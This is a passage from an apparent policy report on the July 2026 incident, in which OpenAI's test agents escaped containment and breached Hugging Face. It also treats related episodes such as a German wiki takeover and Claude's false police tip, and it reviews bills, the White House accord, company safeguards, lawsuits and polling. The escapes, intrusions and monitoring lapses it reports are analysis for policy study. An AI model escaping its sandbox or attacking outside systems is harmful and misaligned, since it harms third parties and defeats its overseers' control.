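| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Statements by victim and developer | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Limited data and credentials | Letters and a bill within two weeks |
| German wiki, September 2026 | Thousands of public edits | Reuters and independent researchers | A website disrupted | Renewed calls for mandatory disclosure |
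| False police tip, October 2026 | A form marked as spam | Anthropic | Almost none | A police complaint |

Having a named victim cannot be the main reason the Hugging Face breach drew so much attention. The Mexican tax authority is better known to the public than Hugging Face and lost far more. Members of Congress also did not propose a bill until the day after OpenAI's announcement, six days after Hugging Face had named itself as the victim.

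Those five days are the closest thing to an experiment in this set of events, because people already knew who the victim was and that an AI agent had carried out the attack. OpenAI's announcement added a leading company's confirmation, revealed whose models were responsible, and made clear that no human had ordered the attack. Any of the three could have caused the stronger reaction. Officials might have responded to Hugging Face's account alone if they had had more than five days.

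Digital Spirits suggests that the source may have mattered most, since the companies themselves stressed how serious these incidents were. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the breach marked "an important moment for AI safety". But Anthropic had also published a prominent report on the Chinese espionage campaign, and policymakers in Washington lost interest within weeks. A company's emphasis may therefore draw attention to an incident without sustaining it.

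Greater autonomy is a better explanation, if it means that nobody intended the attack. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, describes the attack as the first known case of an AI system choosing a target and attacking it from start to finish against its developer's intentions. People had directed the Chinese campaign, researchers had told Mythos Preview to escape, and criminals had deployed JadePuffer's agents, though those agents needed little help. Officials already have laws and agencies for dealing with spies and criminals, but a company that breaks into another by accident fits none of the usual categories.

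The Hugging Face breach also made a good story. A reporter in Fortune (2026) compared Hugging Face's 23-page report to a "strange, stapled sci-fi novel", and it is easy to understand a model that breaks out of a test to steal the answers. The false police tip spread for a similar reason, although it did almost no harm. However, a model that escapes and then writes to its supervisor is also a good story, and few people noticed that one in April. Because it is easy to call a story clear after it has spread, a fairer test would be to give people short summaries of all nine events and ask them to rank the stories before they know what followed.

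The order of events probably also mattered. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor quoted by Kahn and Forlini, doubted that the Hugging Face breach alone would lead to regulation, but thought Mythos had already alarmed American policymakers. This fits punctuated equilibrium theory, in which an event has a larger effect if support for the existing policy is already weakening. If the same breach had happened in November 2025, when the administration still favoured leaving AI companies alone, it might have led to another shared hearing.

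Nine events are too few to distinguish between five explanations, especially since analysts chose most of the events for being striking. The absence of a human attacker and the earlier alarm over Mythos fit the record best, and a planner could reasonably assign a higher probability to a reaction when both conditions hold.

### Disclosure as advertisement

Law professor Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that OpenAI's apology also served as an advertisement. OpenAI described models so capable and determined that they broke out of confinement, and it enrolled Hugging Face in a programme that provides the same models for defence. Klonick objects to what the historian Lee Vinsel calls "criti-hype", criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about its products and so helps to sell them. She does not claim that OpenAI staged the breach.

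She thinks this framing leads to misdirected policy. A legislature that sees the problem as an overpowering machine will want an emergency off switch, but outside audits, incident reporting and liability for harm to others are better remedies if the problem is a company that turned off its safeguards and contained its models badly.

OpenAI's later account supports much of this. The company had not run its usual monitoring on the tests, and it estimates that the system it was using by August would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But Klonick's conclusion that "someone left the door open" goes too far, because the agents found flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's makers knew about, and did so again after the company had repaired its systems. Both the model and the company failed, so a rule that addressed only one of them would leave much of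 the danger.

The advertising theory does not easily explain the German wiki episode either. It showed agents coordinating on a large scale, which would have been equally good advertising, yet OpenAI did not disclose it until Reuters did. In July the company had much less choice, because Hugging Face had already told the public and the police. OpenAI may well have tried to benefit from a disclosure it was forced to make, which would explain its tone, but that gives little reason to expect companies to disclose such incidents voluntarily.

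Anthropic slanted its first account the opposite way, putting most of the blame on a configuration mistake. It later decided that its models had behaved worse than it had thought. Both slants may have been unintentional, since the two companies were writing within days of discovering the incidents.

### How warnings fade

Some harms never produce a single incident that draws wide attention. OpenAI expects attacks by AI agents to become more common as capable models spread. If most of these attacks are small, they could do serious damage in total without any one of them making the news.

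Suppose such attacks cost 3,000 small companies $200,000 each over three months. The total is $600 million, but each company sees only its own loss, and many will blame a weak password instead of AI. An attack that cost one bank $600 million would be a focusing event. The small attacks might still attract attention as a worsening statistic, but only if a regulator collects reports of them, and much of the damage will be done before the reports are counted.

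Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that wake-up moments add up is consistent with this. Officials saw something new in both Mythos and the Hugging Face breach, but after thousands of phishing attacks, another one mostly leads them to expect more.

Organisations can come to discount warnings before outsiders hear them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986, although engineers had argued against it. Engineers had found erosion in the seals of the booster rockets on earlier flights. Each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable, until people who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was unsafe. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. A practice that violates a safety norm comes to seem normal because it has not yet led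 to disaster, even if nobody acts in bad faith.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes four causes of this drift and argues that all four are present at AI companies. Competition puts cautious companies at a disadvantage. People take past success as proof of safety. The division of labour keeps information away from people who could act on it. Outside overseers lose their independence, as when Boeing employees did much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX on behalf of the American aviation regulator.

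The July incidents offer some support for each cause except competition, whose effect is hard to see from outside. OpenAI's internal team saw agents reach the internet in late May, but the leaders who responded to the July outage did not understand what was happening. Anthropic had described milder forms of the same recklessness in earlier system cards. The UK AI Security Institute gave models internet access as a standard part of its cyber tests until one of them misused it, so the drift is not limited to companies. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach got a few days at OpenAI's offices and a scope of roughly one week. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on the companies for future access.

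This evidence still falls short of proof. Barkett and colleagues chose three famous failures because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that such cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster. OpenAI's account also gives clearer evidence that a message failed to reach the right people than that a norm changed. To show normalization, an investigator would need records of staff seeing repeated escapes and deciding they were acceptable. Both companies acted firmly once outsiders were involved. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found suspicious runs, and OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of that kind.

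According to CNAS, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research points out that companies face more pressure to disclose an incident if it harms someone else. Suppose that a company's agents escape their test environments ten times a year and reach another organisation's systems twice. If the company discloses 80 percent of the incidents that affect outsiders and 10 percent of the rest, the public hears of 2.4 a year on average. If better containment then halves the number that reach outsiders, the public hears of 1.7, although the agents still escape their test environments ten times a year.

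## What governments, courts and companies did after July 2026

By early December 2026, four and a half months after OpenAI admitted that its models had hacked Hugging Face, the United States had no new federal rule on the safety of advanced AI. Members of Congress had written many letters and several bills, and President Trump had signed a pact with the largest AI companies that he called "morally binding". The companies had changed how they test their models, and European regulators were preparing formal investigations.

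These steps fall into four groups that put very different amounts of pressure on AI developers: attention, proposals, voluntary measures and binding rules. Attention includes letters, hearings and inquiries. Proposals are bills or drafts that nobody has adopted yet. Voluntary measures are steps that companies take without being legally required to. Binding rules are those that a government or court can enforce, and only they can end the response lag.

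### Two bills in two days

By 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, House members from both parties had put forward two proposals. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced one of them, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require a reliable way to shut down the most powerful models. In an emergency, such as a model escaping its developer's control, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut the model down or limit it. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) gives the maximum penalties as $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch and $20 million a day for disobeying an order.

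Six House members, possibly including some of those already mentioned, proposed independent security audits of the most powerful models. The Commerce Department would accredit the auditors, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

The bill fits Klonick's prediction that legislators would want an emergency off switch, but a kill switch would probably not have stopped the July breach. Nobody knew whose models were responsible until 20 July, so officials would not have known which company to give the order to. An audit had a better chance of helping, but only if the auditors had examined internal testing as well as the model, because OpenAI was not running its usual monitoring on the tests.

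Before OpenAI's announcement, Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, had suggested that companies should submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency for testing before release. Afterwards he said the breach showed why such testing was needed. This resembles Kingdon's idea that people attach existing solutions to new problems. The match is imperfect because the breach happened during a company's own tests and involved a model it had not yet released.

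Most reactions that summer were statements and letters from lawmakers. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on AI and telecommunications, Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, used the breach to argue that the federal government must lead the testing of advanced models. On 31 July, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, in a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). Rozen (2026) reports in *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* that on 10 August House Democrats sent OpenAI a letter with 29 signatures and Anthropic a letter with 22. Some members may have signed both, so the 51 signatures may represent fewer than 51 people.

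Trump had said three days earlier that lawmakers wanted to regulate the industry "out of business". Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, had cancelled a session before the August recess at which the committee could have amended and voted on AI legislation. He said he wanted to focus on child safety.

### State attorneys general

State attorneys general can investigate and sue companies without waiting for Congress. In early August, 15 Republican attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird told OpenAI to preserve its records and halt certain high-risk cybersecurity tests. On 23 September, the attorneys general of 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa, led by New York's Letitia James, urged Congress to regulate advanced AI immediately.

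*Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026) notes that Oklahoma was the only state on both letters. Together, the letters therefore cover up to 38 states. The two groups agreed mainly that something had gone wrong. The Republicans wanted evidence and a halt to some of one company's tests, while James's group wanted federal oversight of safety testing, government investigations of incidents and public findings.

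James's group also insisted that any federal law leave state AI laws in force. One of these, in New York, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. New York adopted it before the July breach, so it was not a response, but it is one of the few binding rules that would apply to the next breach.

### A second alarm in September

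Congress's attention to the breach might have faded over the summer, but new concerns arose in September. Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki, and current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic issued a series of public warnings about the danger of the companies' products. Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent.

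The employees' warnings appear to have influenced Congress at least as much as the July breach did, although they expressed a belief about the future and did not report a new incident. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that the warnings revived several older bills, including one by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal that would create a federal programme to test advanced AI. The effects of the warnings and the incidents are hard to separate, because the two senators cited agents hacking into public websites when they asked for a vote, and the July breach may have encouraged the employees to speak.

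Senator Hawley opened a Senate subcommittee investigation of OpenAI on 9 September. He accused the company of redacting important details and recklessly continuing its tests, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*. In a letter to OpenAI the same day, Senator Blumenthal also raised reports that the company had restricted independent auditing of the failures (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026).

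The proposal with the most powerful sponsors was still unpublished. Cruz, Senate majority leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would give AI developers a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The bill would let the government block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in court. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also override state AI laws.

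That last provision could make the bill's net effect hard to judge. The same is true of a House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, which would require large developers to publish safety frameworks but suspend state laws on AI development for three years. If Congress replaced New York's 72-hour reporting duty with a requirement to publish a general plan, a law prompted by an AI accident could leave officials with less information about later accidents.

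Republican leaders showed little interest in acting quickly. On 14 September Trump called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could police themselves. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, saw no solution that would get a vote soon, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The House was due to leave for six weeks, until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards.

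Trump also wrote that the government already had tremendous power over AI companies. The June export controls on Anthropic's models give this claim some support. The controls formally restricted only foreigners, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it had to suspend access for everyone. The administration could therefore act within days and without a new law, but it chose not to after the July breach.

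### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Each company promised to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, give its oversight staff enough power to do their jobs, and ensure that models do not hack into other systems in unintended ways. Each also promised to work with an independent external auditor to check whether these controls worked, and to set up a board committee to review internal and external auditors' reports.

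The accord is voluntary, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism for enforcing it. According to the text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. The companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

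Unlike the Kill Switch Act, the promise about hacking addresses what went wrong in July. The auditing promise is weaker than the House bill of 23 July, which would have the Commerce Department accredit auditors. If a company can choose its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to avoid offending it.

American nuclear power companies also policed themselves after Three Mile Island, but the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspected them all, and a federal regulator with legal powers backed it. The AI accord creates neither a shared inspection body nor a regulator.

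Also on 29 September, Trump signed an order on AI that did bind federal agencies, but only in the terminology they use. It replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026).

In the Senate that day, Warner asked for unanimous consent to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. The board would set enforceable standards and get access to new models at least 45 days before release. Companies would have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. Cruz objected, which was enough to stop the bill. He said it gave the board too much authority, and he preferred a role for independent judges. A single objection is little evidence of how many senators would have voted for the bill, but Roll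 Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Johnson praised the industry's principles and declined to promise any legislation.

Warner's reporting rule might have changed what happened in July. OpenAI's staff noticed agents reaching the internet without permission in late May. A 30-day deadline would have required the company to tell officials by late June, about two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The rule would have helped only if it covered escapes that had not yet harmed anyone, and if officials had understood the report better than OpenAI's own leaders did.

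Another Democrat, Brian Schatz, in effect described a small reaction function: the Senate should return to Washington if AI caused a catastrophic event before the election, and otherwise take up the subject in the weeks between the election and the new Congress. Hawley called for mandatory testing before release and planned a bill with Democrat Chris Murphy to make AI companies liable for harm. A Senate hearing followed on 30 September.

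Trump had talked of a committee of about ten people to watch over the accord. In early October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. A group at that level could act quickly, but the announcement created no duties for companies. Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, reports that a regulatory framework from the order Trump signed in June was still unreleased on 6 October.

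### What the companies changed

The companies acted sooner than legislators and addressed the causes of the incidents more directly. On 18 August, four weeks after its announcement, OpenAI said it would pause some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). Even so, another research model gained limited internet access in September, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It also halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September over safety concerns.

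OpenAI set out its new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a model is safe enough. The company reviews each model before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

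OpenAI built its own kill switch while the Kill Switch Act was still in committee. It is likely to be more useful than a government order, because the people who operate it can see what their own models are doing. But they have to notice a problem before they can use the switch, and in July it took them more than a week to notice.

Anthropic took a similar step on 9 October, when it disclosed Claude's unintended actions on real websites and suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. The suspension should prevent further false police tips from test runs. It may also make the tests less realistic, since a model that will use the internet after release has to behave well there.

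Because all of these measures are voluntary, a company can drop them when a competitor catches up, and its competitors don't have to adopt them. A statute takes longer to enact but is harder to abandon. For a safety plan, company measures matter most in the first months after an incident, when a law is unlikely to be in force.

Companies also tried to influence legislation. On 16 October *Politico* published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

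The Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft reverses this burden, since the government could block a model first and the company would have to go to court to get the block lifted. That difference could determine whether a dangerous model stays available while a judge considers the evidence. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, although the company called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly called for slower AI development, so the leak gave critics a reason to compare the company's warnings with the powers it was willing to accept.

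### Courts, Brussels and Beijing

Lawyers in a San Francisco class action argue that the Hugging Face breach violated California's law against computer intrusion, and that OpenAI cannot use the agents' autonomy as a defense. If a court agrees, developers would face damages for similar accidents without a new statute.

Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a second, more ambitious suit on 12 November against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws on unfair business practices. They want a court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026). A judge may well hesitate to use a consumer law to stop an entire industry. Neither case had produced a binding ruling by early December, but lawsuits can influence companies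 before anyone wins. In its share prospectus, Anthropic warned potential investors about "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

On 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI's announcement, the European Commission gained the power under the EU's AI Act to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act had set that date in 2024, so its closeness to the breach was a coincidence.

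By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that it planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. The Commission has not yet issued an order or a fine, so its response still counts only as attention. But companies have more reason to answer a regulator that can fine them than a member of Congress who can only send more letters. Some lawyers also think the AI Act's research exemption covers internal tests. If they are right, Europe's binding rule would not apply to the kind of testing that caused the July breach.

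During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. Its purpose resembles that of the notification treaty after Chernobyl, but such a channel has little effect unless governments feel obliged to use it. Days later, Trump said he had not wanted to do anything with China because the United States was ahead. Singapore went further and proposed a United Nations convention on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

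In November, China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay that month warning that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. These are proposals and signs of official attention, and China may have planned the legislation anyway. Still, they weaken one American argument against regulation, Trump's September claim that Xi would do nothing to stand in AI's way.

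### A new Congress, but the same president

Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections and will take over in January 2027. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) contrasts their plans with those of the outgoing Republican majority, which mostly promoted AI and declined to restrict it. Trahan, whose bill predates the election, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters backed guardrails. People may have voted for Democrats for many other reasons, but the new majorities will control which bills get hearings and votes.

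Twenty-six House members, seven of them Republicans, launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on 19 November. The informal group will promote safety bills and arrange expert briefings after incidents. Its founders cited the July breach as a reason for Congress to act (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). By comparison, discussion of the Chinese espionage campaign of November 2025 had largely stopped within two months.

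Bills were still in committee at the start of December, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Schatz had suggested that the Senate deal with the subject in the weeks after the election, but it had not yet done so.

One binding federal rule on AI took effect, on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). The rule is meant to slow Chinese AI development and does not require American developers to test or contain their models. A planner who only counted new federal AI rules after July would find this one, but would not learn anything from it about the response to the breach.

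### What the July breach caused

The table lists the main steps and the most likely cause of each. Our choices of cause are judgments, because most of these steps had more than one cause.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Kind | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Export controls on two Anthropic models | Binding rule, lifted that month | Fear of the models' hacking ability |
| 23 July | Kill Switch Act and audit bill | Proposals | The July breach |
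| 31 July to 10 August | Letters from House members and 15 attorneys general | Attention | The July breach |
| 2 August | EU enforcement powers | Binding rule | A date set in 2024 |
| 18 August | OpenAI's first pause | Voluntary measure | The July breach |
| 9 September | Hawley's investigation | Attention | The breach and later revelations |
| Mid-September | Senate draft on duty of care | Proposal | Earlier work, with new urgency |
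| 20 September | OpenAI's second pause | Voluntary measure | Another model reaching the internet |
| 23 September | Letter from 26 attorneys general | Attention | The breach and the September warnings |
| 29 September | White House accord | Voluntary measure | The September warnings, on top of the breach |
| 9 October | Anthropic's suspension of internet access | Voluntary measure | Its own later incidents |
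| 19 November | Chip licences | Binding rule | Rivalry with China |
| 19 November | House safety caucus | Attention | The July breach |

Every binding rule in the table either comes from before July or has a different purpose. The proposals also draw more on earlier work than their timing suggests. The draft Great American AI Act was circulating before the breach, Thune and Klobuchar were building on a bill they had worked on in the previous Congress, and Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced theirs in 2025. The Kill Switch Act's sponsors had probably started earlier too, because the bill came out within two days and already assigned duties to agencies and set two levels of fines.

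The breach most clearly caused the letters, the investigations and OpenAI's first pause. It probably helped the bills mainly by giving existing ideas a vivid example and perhaps more sponsors. If Congress passes one of them in 2027, the election will also be part of the reason, because it changed who decides which bills get a vote.

### Slow progress or deflection

People who think the response is working can point out that 137 days, the time from OpenAI's announcement to 5 December, is short for passing a law. Congress needed eight or nine months after the sulfanilamide poisonings, even though it already had a bill and more than a hundred people had died. The July breach killed nobody but still led to bills with sponsors from both parties, and the accord leaves room for a law. Its audits could give legislators a tested model to copy, much as the nuclear industry later copied INPO worldwide.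 By this account, Congress is moving at its usual slow pace, and the companies' measures reduce the danger in the meantime.

The argument that the response was deflected starts from the fact that the accord helped both politicians and companies. Trump and Johnson faced pressure to regulate five weeks before an election, and the companies faced pressure while some of them were preparing to sell shares to the public. A signing ceremony gave both a way to respond to that pressure. The Straits Times notes that Greg Brockman, the OpenAI president who signed for the company, and his wife had given $25 million to a political committee aligned with Trump. That is a reason for suspicion, but companies that had already asked for regulation would have found it hard to refuse an invitation to sign a safety pledge.

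Even if there had been no accord, however, Congress would almost certainly have gone home without passing a law. Johnson had rejected regulation and Barrasso had ruled out an early vote two weeks before the accord. The accord's influence will be easier to judge in 2027, when Democrats can bring a bill to a vote and opponents can argue that the companies' promises make it unnecessary.

So far, the White House has mostly deflected, while Congress has made some slow progress. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expects stiff opposition from the administration. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of both chambers.

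Suppose, with invented figures, that the new House has an 80 percent chance of passing a mandatory testing bill, the Senate then has a 30 percent chance of finding 60 votes for it, and Trump then has a 50 percent chance of signing it. The bill would have a 12 percent chance of becoming law. Another serious incident might raise the Senate's chance to 60 percent and the chance of a signature to 70 percent, which would raise the total to about 34 percent. A large Democratic victory in the House could raise the original 12 percent only to 15 percent, because the House is not the main obstacle.

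Whether companies acted faster than legislatures depends on whether one compares proposals or adopted measures. House members proposed bills two days after OpenAI's announcement, as fast as any company reacted. OpenAI announced its first pause after four weeks, while Congress had adopted nothing after nineteen weeks. If AI systems improve substantially every few months, a rule that takes a year to adopt will apply to different models from those that prompted it. A bill that names a specific test or containment method could be out of date by the time it takes effect, but a duty to report incidents would still apply.

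## Polls and experiments on AI incidents and public opinion

Most Americans already wanted stricter rules for AI before the Hugging Face breach became public. In June 2026, 89 percent of adults supported an independent review of the most powerful AI systems before release, although no federal law required one. The breach therefore couldn't add much to that support. It could still have raised the issue's salience, meaning how much voters and politicians care about it compared with other issues. Very few polls asked about salience in the same words before and after July.

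### Support before the breach

The 89 percent figure comes from *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a poll of 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June by Verasight, a polling company that also sponsored it. The same share of respondents would require companies to publish the results of their safety tests, and 80 percent would let the federal government block a risky system.

A week earlier, the AI Policy Institute, which publishes polls to inform policymakers, had surveyed 1,007 likely voters for its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Asked to choose between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, 78 percent chose standards and 8 percent chose no regulation. Among Republicans, 77 percent chose standards. Of all voters surveyed, 86 percent agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch.

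Some of these questions made it easy to say yes. The institute's description of mandatory standards mentioned stopping AI from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control, while the alternative left users responsible for anything illegal. The off-switch question didn't mention any drawback. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, did mention one, and 86 percent still supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". But 77 percent of the same respondents wanted companies to slow down or stop, so most would not have seen slower development as a drawback. A question that mentioned higher prices or worse products would be a harder test.

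### Why one poll cannot be subtracted from another

These polls can't be used to measure whether the breach changed public opinion, because the three pollsters asked different questions, and one interviewed likely voters while the others interviewed all adults. Going from the AI Policy Institute's 78 percent in June to Quinnipiac's 86 percent in September gives an increase of eight points, but starting from Verasight's 89 percent gives a decrease of three.

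Wording alone can shift poll answers more than most incidents would. The AI Policy Institute asked the same voters about federal oversight in eight ways over two days, and support ranged from 59 to 78 percent. It also found that an identically worded ban on local data centres won 57 percent when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, but 38 percent when the alternative was data centres with guardrails.

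Questions about human extinction vary even more. In March, YouGov found that 41 percent of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. In September, about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), and 73 percent told Quinnipiac they were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The higher numbers may reflect the different wording rather than a steep rise in concern, because a person who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent could easily be "somewhat concerned" about a potential threat without expecting any technology to end the human race.

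The answer options a poll offers can also affect its results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 percent held this view in February. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports 64 percent in a late-September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The share of all respondents barely changed, but 16 percent of Pew's respondents chose "not sure". Among those who gave an opinion, the share saying "too quickly" was 75 percent in Pew's poll and 66 percent in the later one, which could suggest that worry had fallen.

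Even one pollster's figures can shift for this reason. In a poll for *The Economist* on 9–11 May, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent thought AI was moving too fast. Three weeks later, when little had changed in AI, YouGov asked a similar question, and the share ranged from 59 percent of independents to 71 percent of Democrats, which implies a lower total.

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys for the website Our World in Data and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one. The size of the gap depended heavily on whether people could choose a middle answer. In Pew's survey, 37 percent chose the middle answer, 52 percent were more concerned than excited, and 9 percent were more excited than concerned.

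### The questions that pollsters repeated

A few pollsters asked the same question before and after July. The most useful series is in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Navigator Research, a progressive polling project. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* has the longest gap between polls, comparing 2023 with September 2026.

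| Pollster | Question | Before July 2026 | After July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Will AI do more harm than good in your daily life? | 55% (March) | 53% (September) |
| Navigator Research | Do you want more regulation of AI? | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October) |
| Navigator Research | Is AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress? | 7% (December 2025) | 11% (August), 16% (September), 21% (October) |
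| YouGov | Are you concerned about AI ending humanity? (liberals) | 42% (2023) | 61% (September) |
| YouGov | The same question (conservatives) | 45% (2023) | 44% (September) |

Quinnipiac's result is the clearest evidence against a large shift in general attitudes. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* gives the March sample as 1,397 adults, and Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* (2026) gives the September sample as 1,202. With samples of that size, the true change was probably between a fall of six points and a rise of two. The big increase, from 44 percent in 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026, came before the breach, so the breach can't have caused it.

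Support for more regulation rose six points in Navigator's polls, but over ten months that also included the announcement of Mythos, the June export controls and a lot of argument about data centres. YouGov's comparison covers three years, so it is even weaker evidence about July.

It does suggest that worry about AI has become more partisan, since all of the increase was among liberals. The AP-NORC poll also suggests this, with 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans saying AI was developing too quickly. That gap of 22 points compares with gaps of nine and five points in YouGov's two polls in May, though the questions differed, so the gap may not have widened that much. A wider gap would matter for forecasting, because the state gun laws that followed mass shootings depended heavily on which party was in power.

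ChatGPT appears to have changed attitudes more than the breach did. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, then stayed between 50 and 52 percent through June 2026. Pew's figures can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effects of GPT-4 and the researchers' warnings that followed.

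*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, covers two rounds of the same questions. The second round ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible for the breach. With that unusually good baseline, a third round could provide a cleaner test of how the breach affected public opinion.

### Telling people about the breach

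Many people didn't know about the breach, so it can't have changed their minds. Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, ran focus groups in which people used dials to react to a script as they heard it. It held separate sessions for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, on 28 and 29 July and again on 13 and 20 August. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that most participants had not heard of the Hugging Face breach before the session, although it had been international news for weeks. Any availability cascade that started in July had therefore not reached them.

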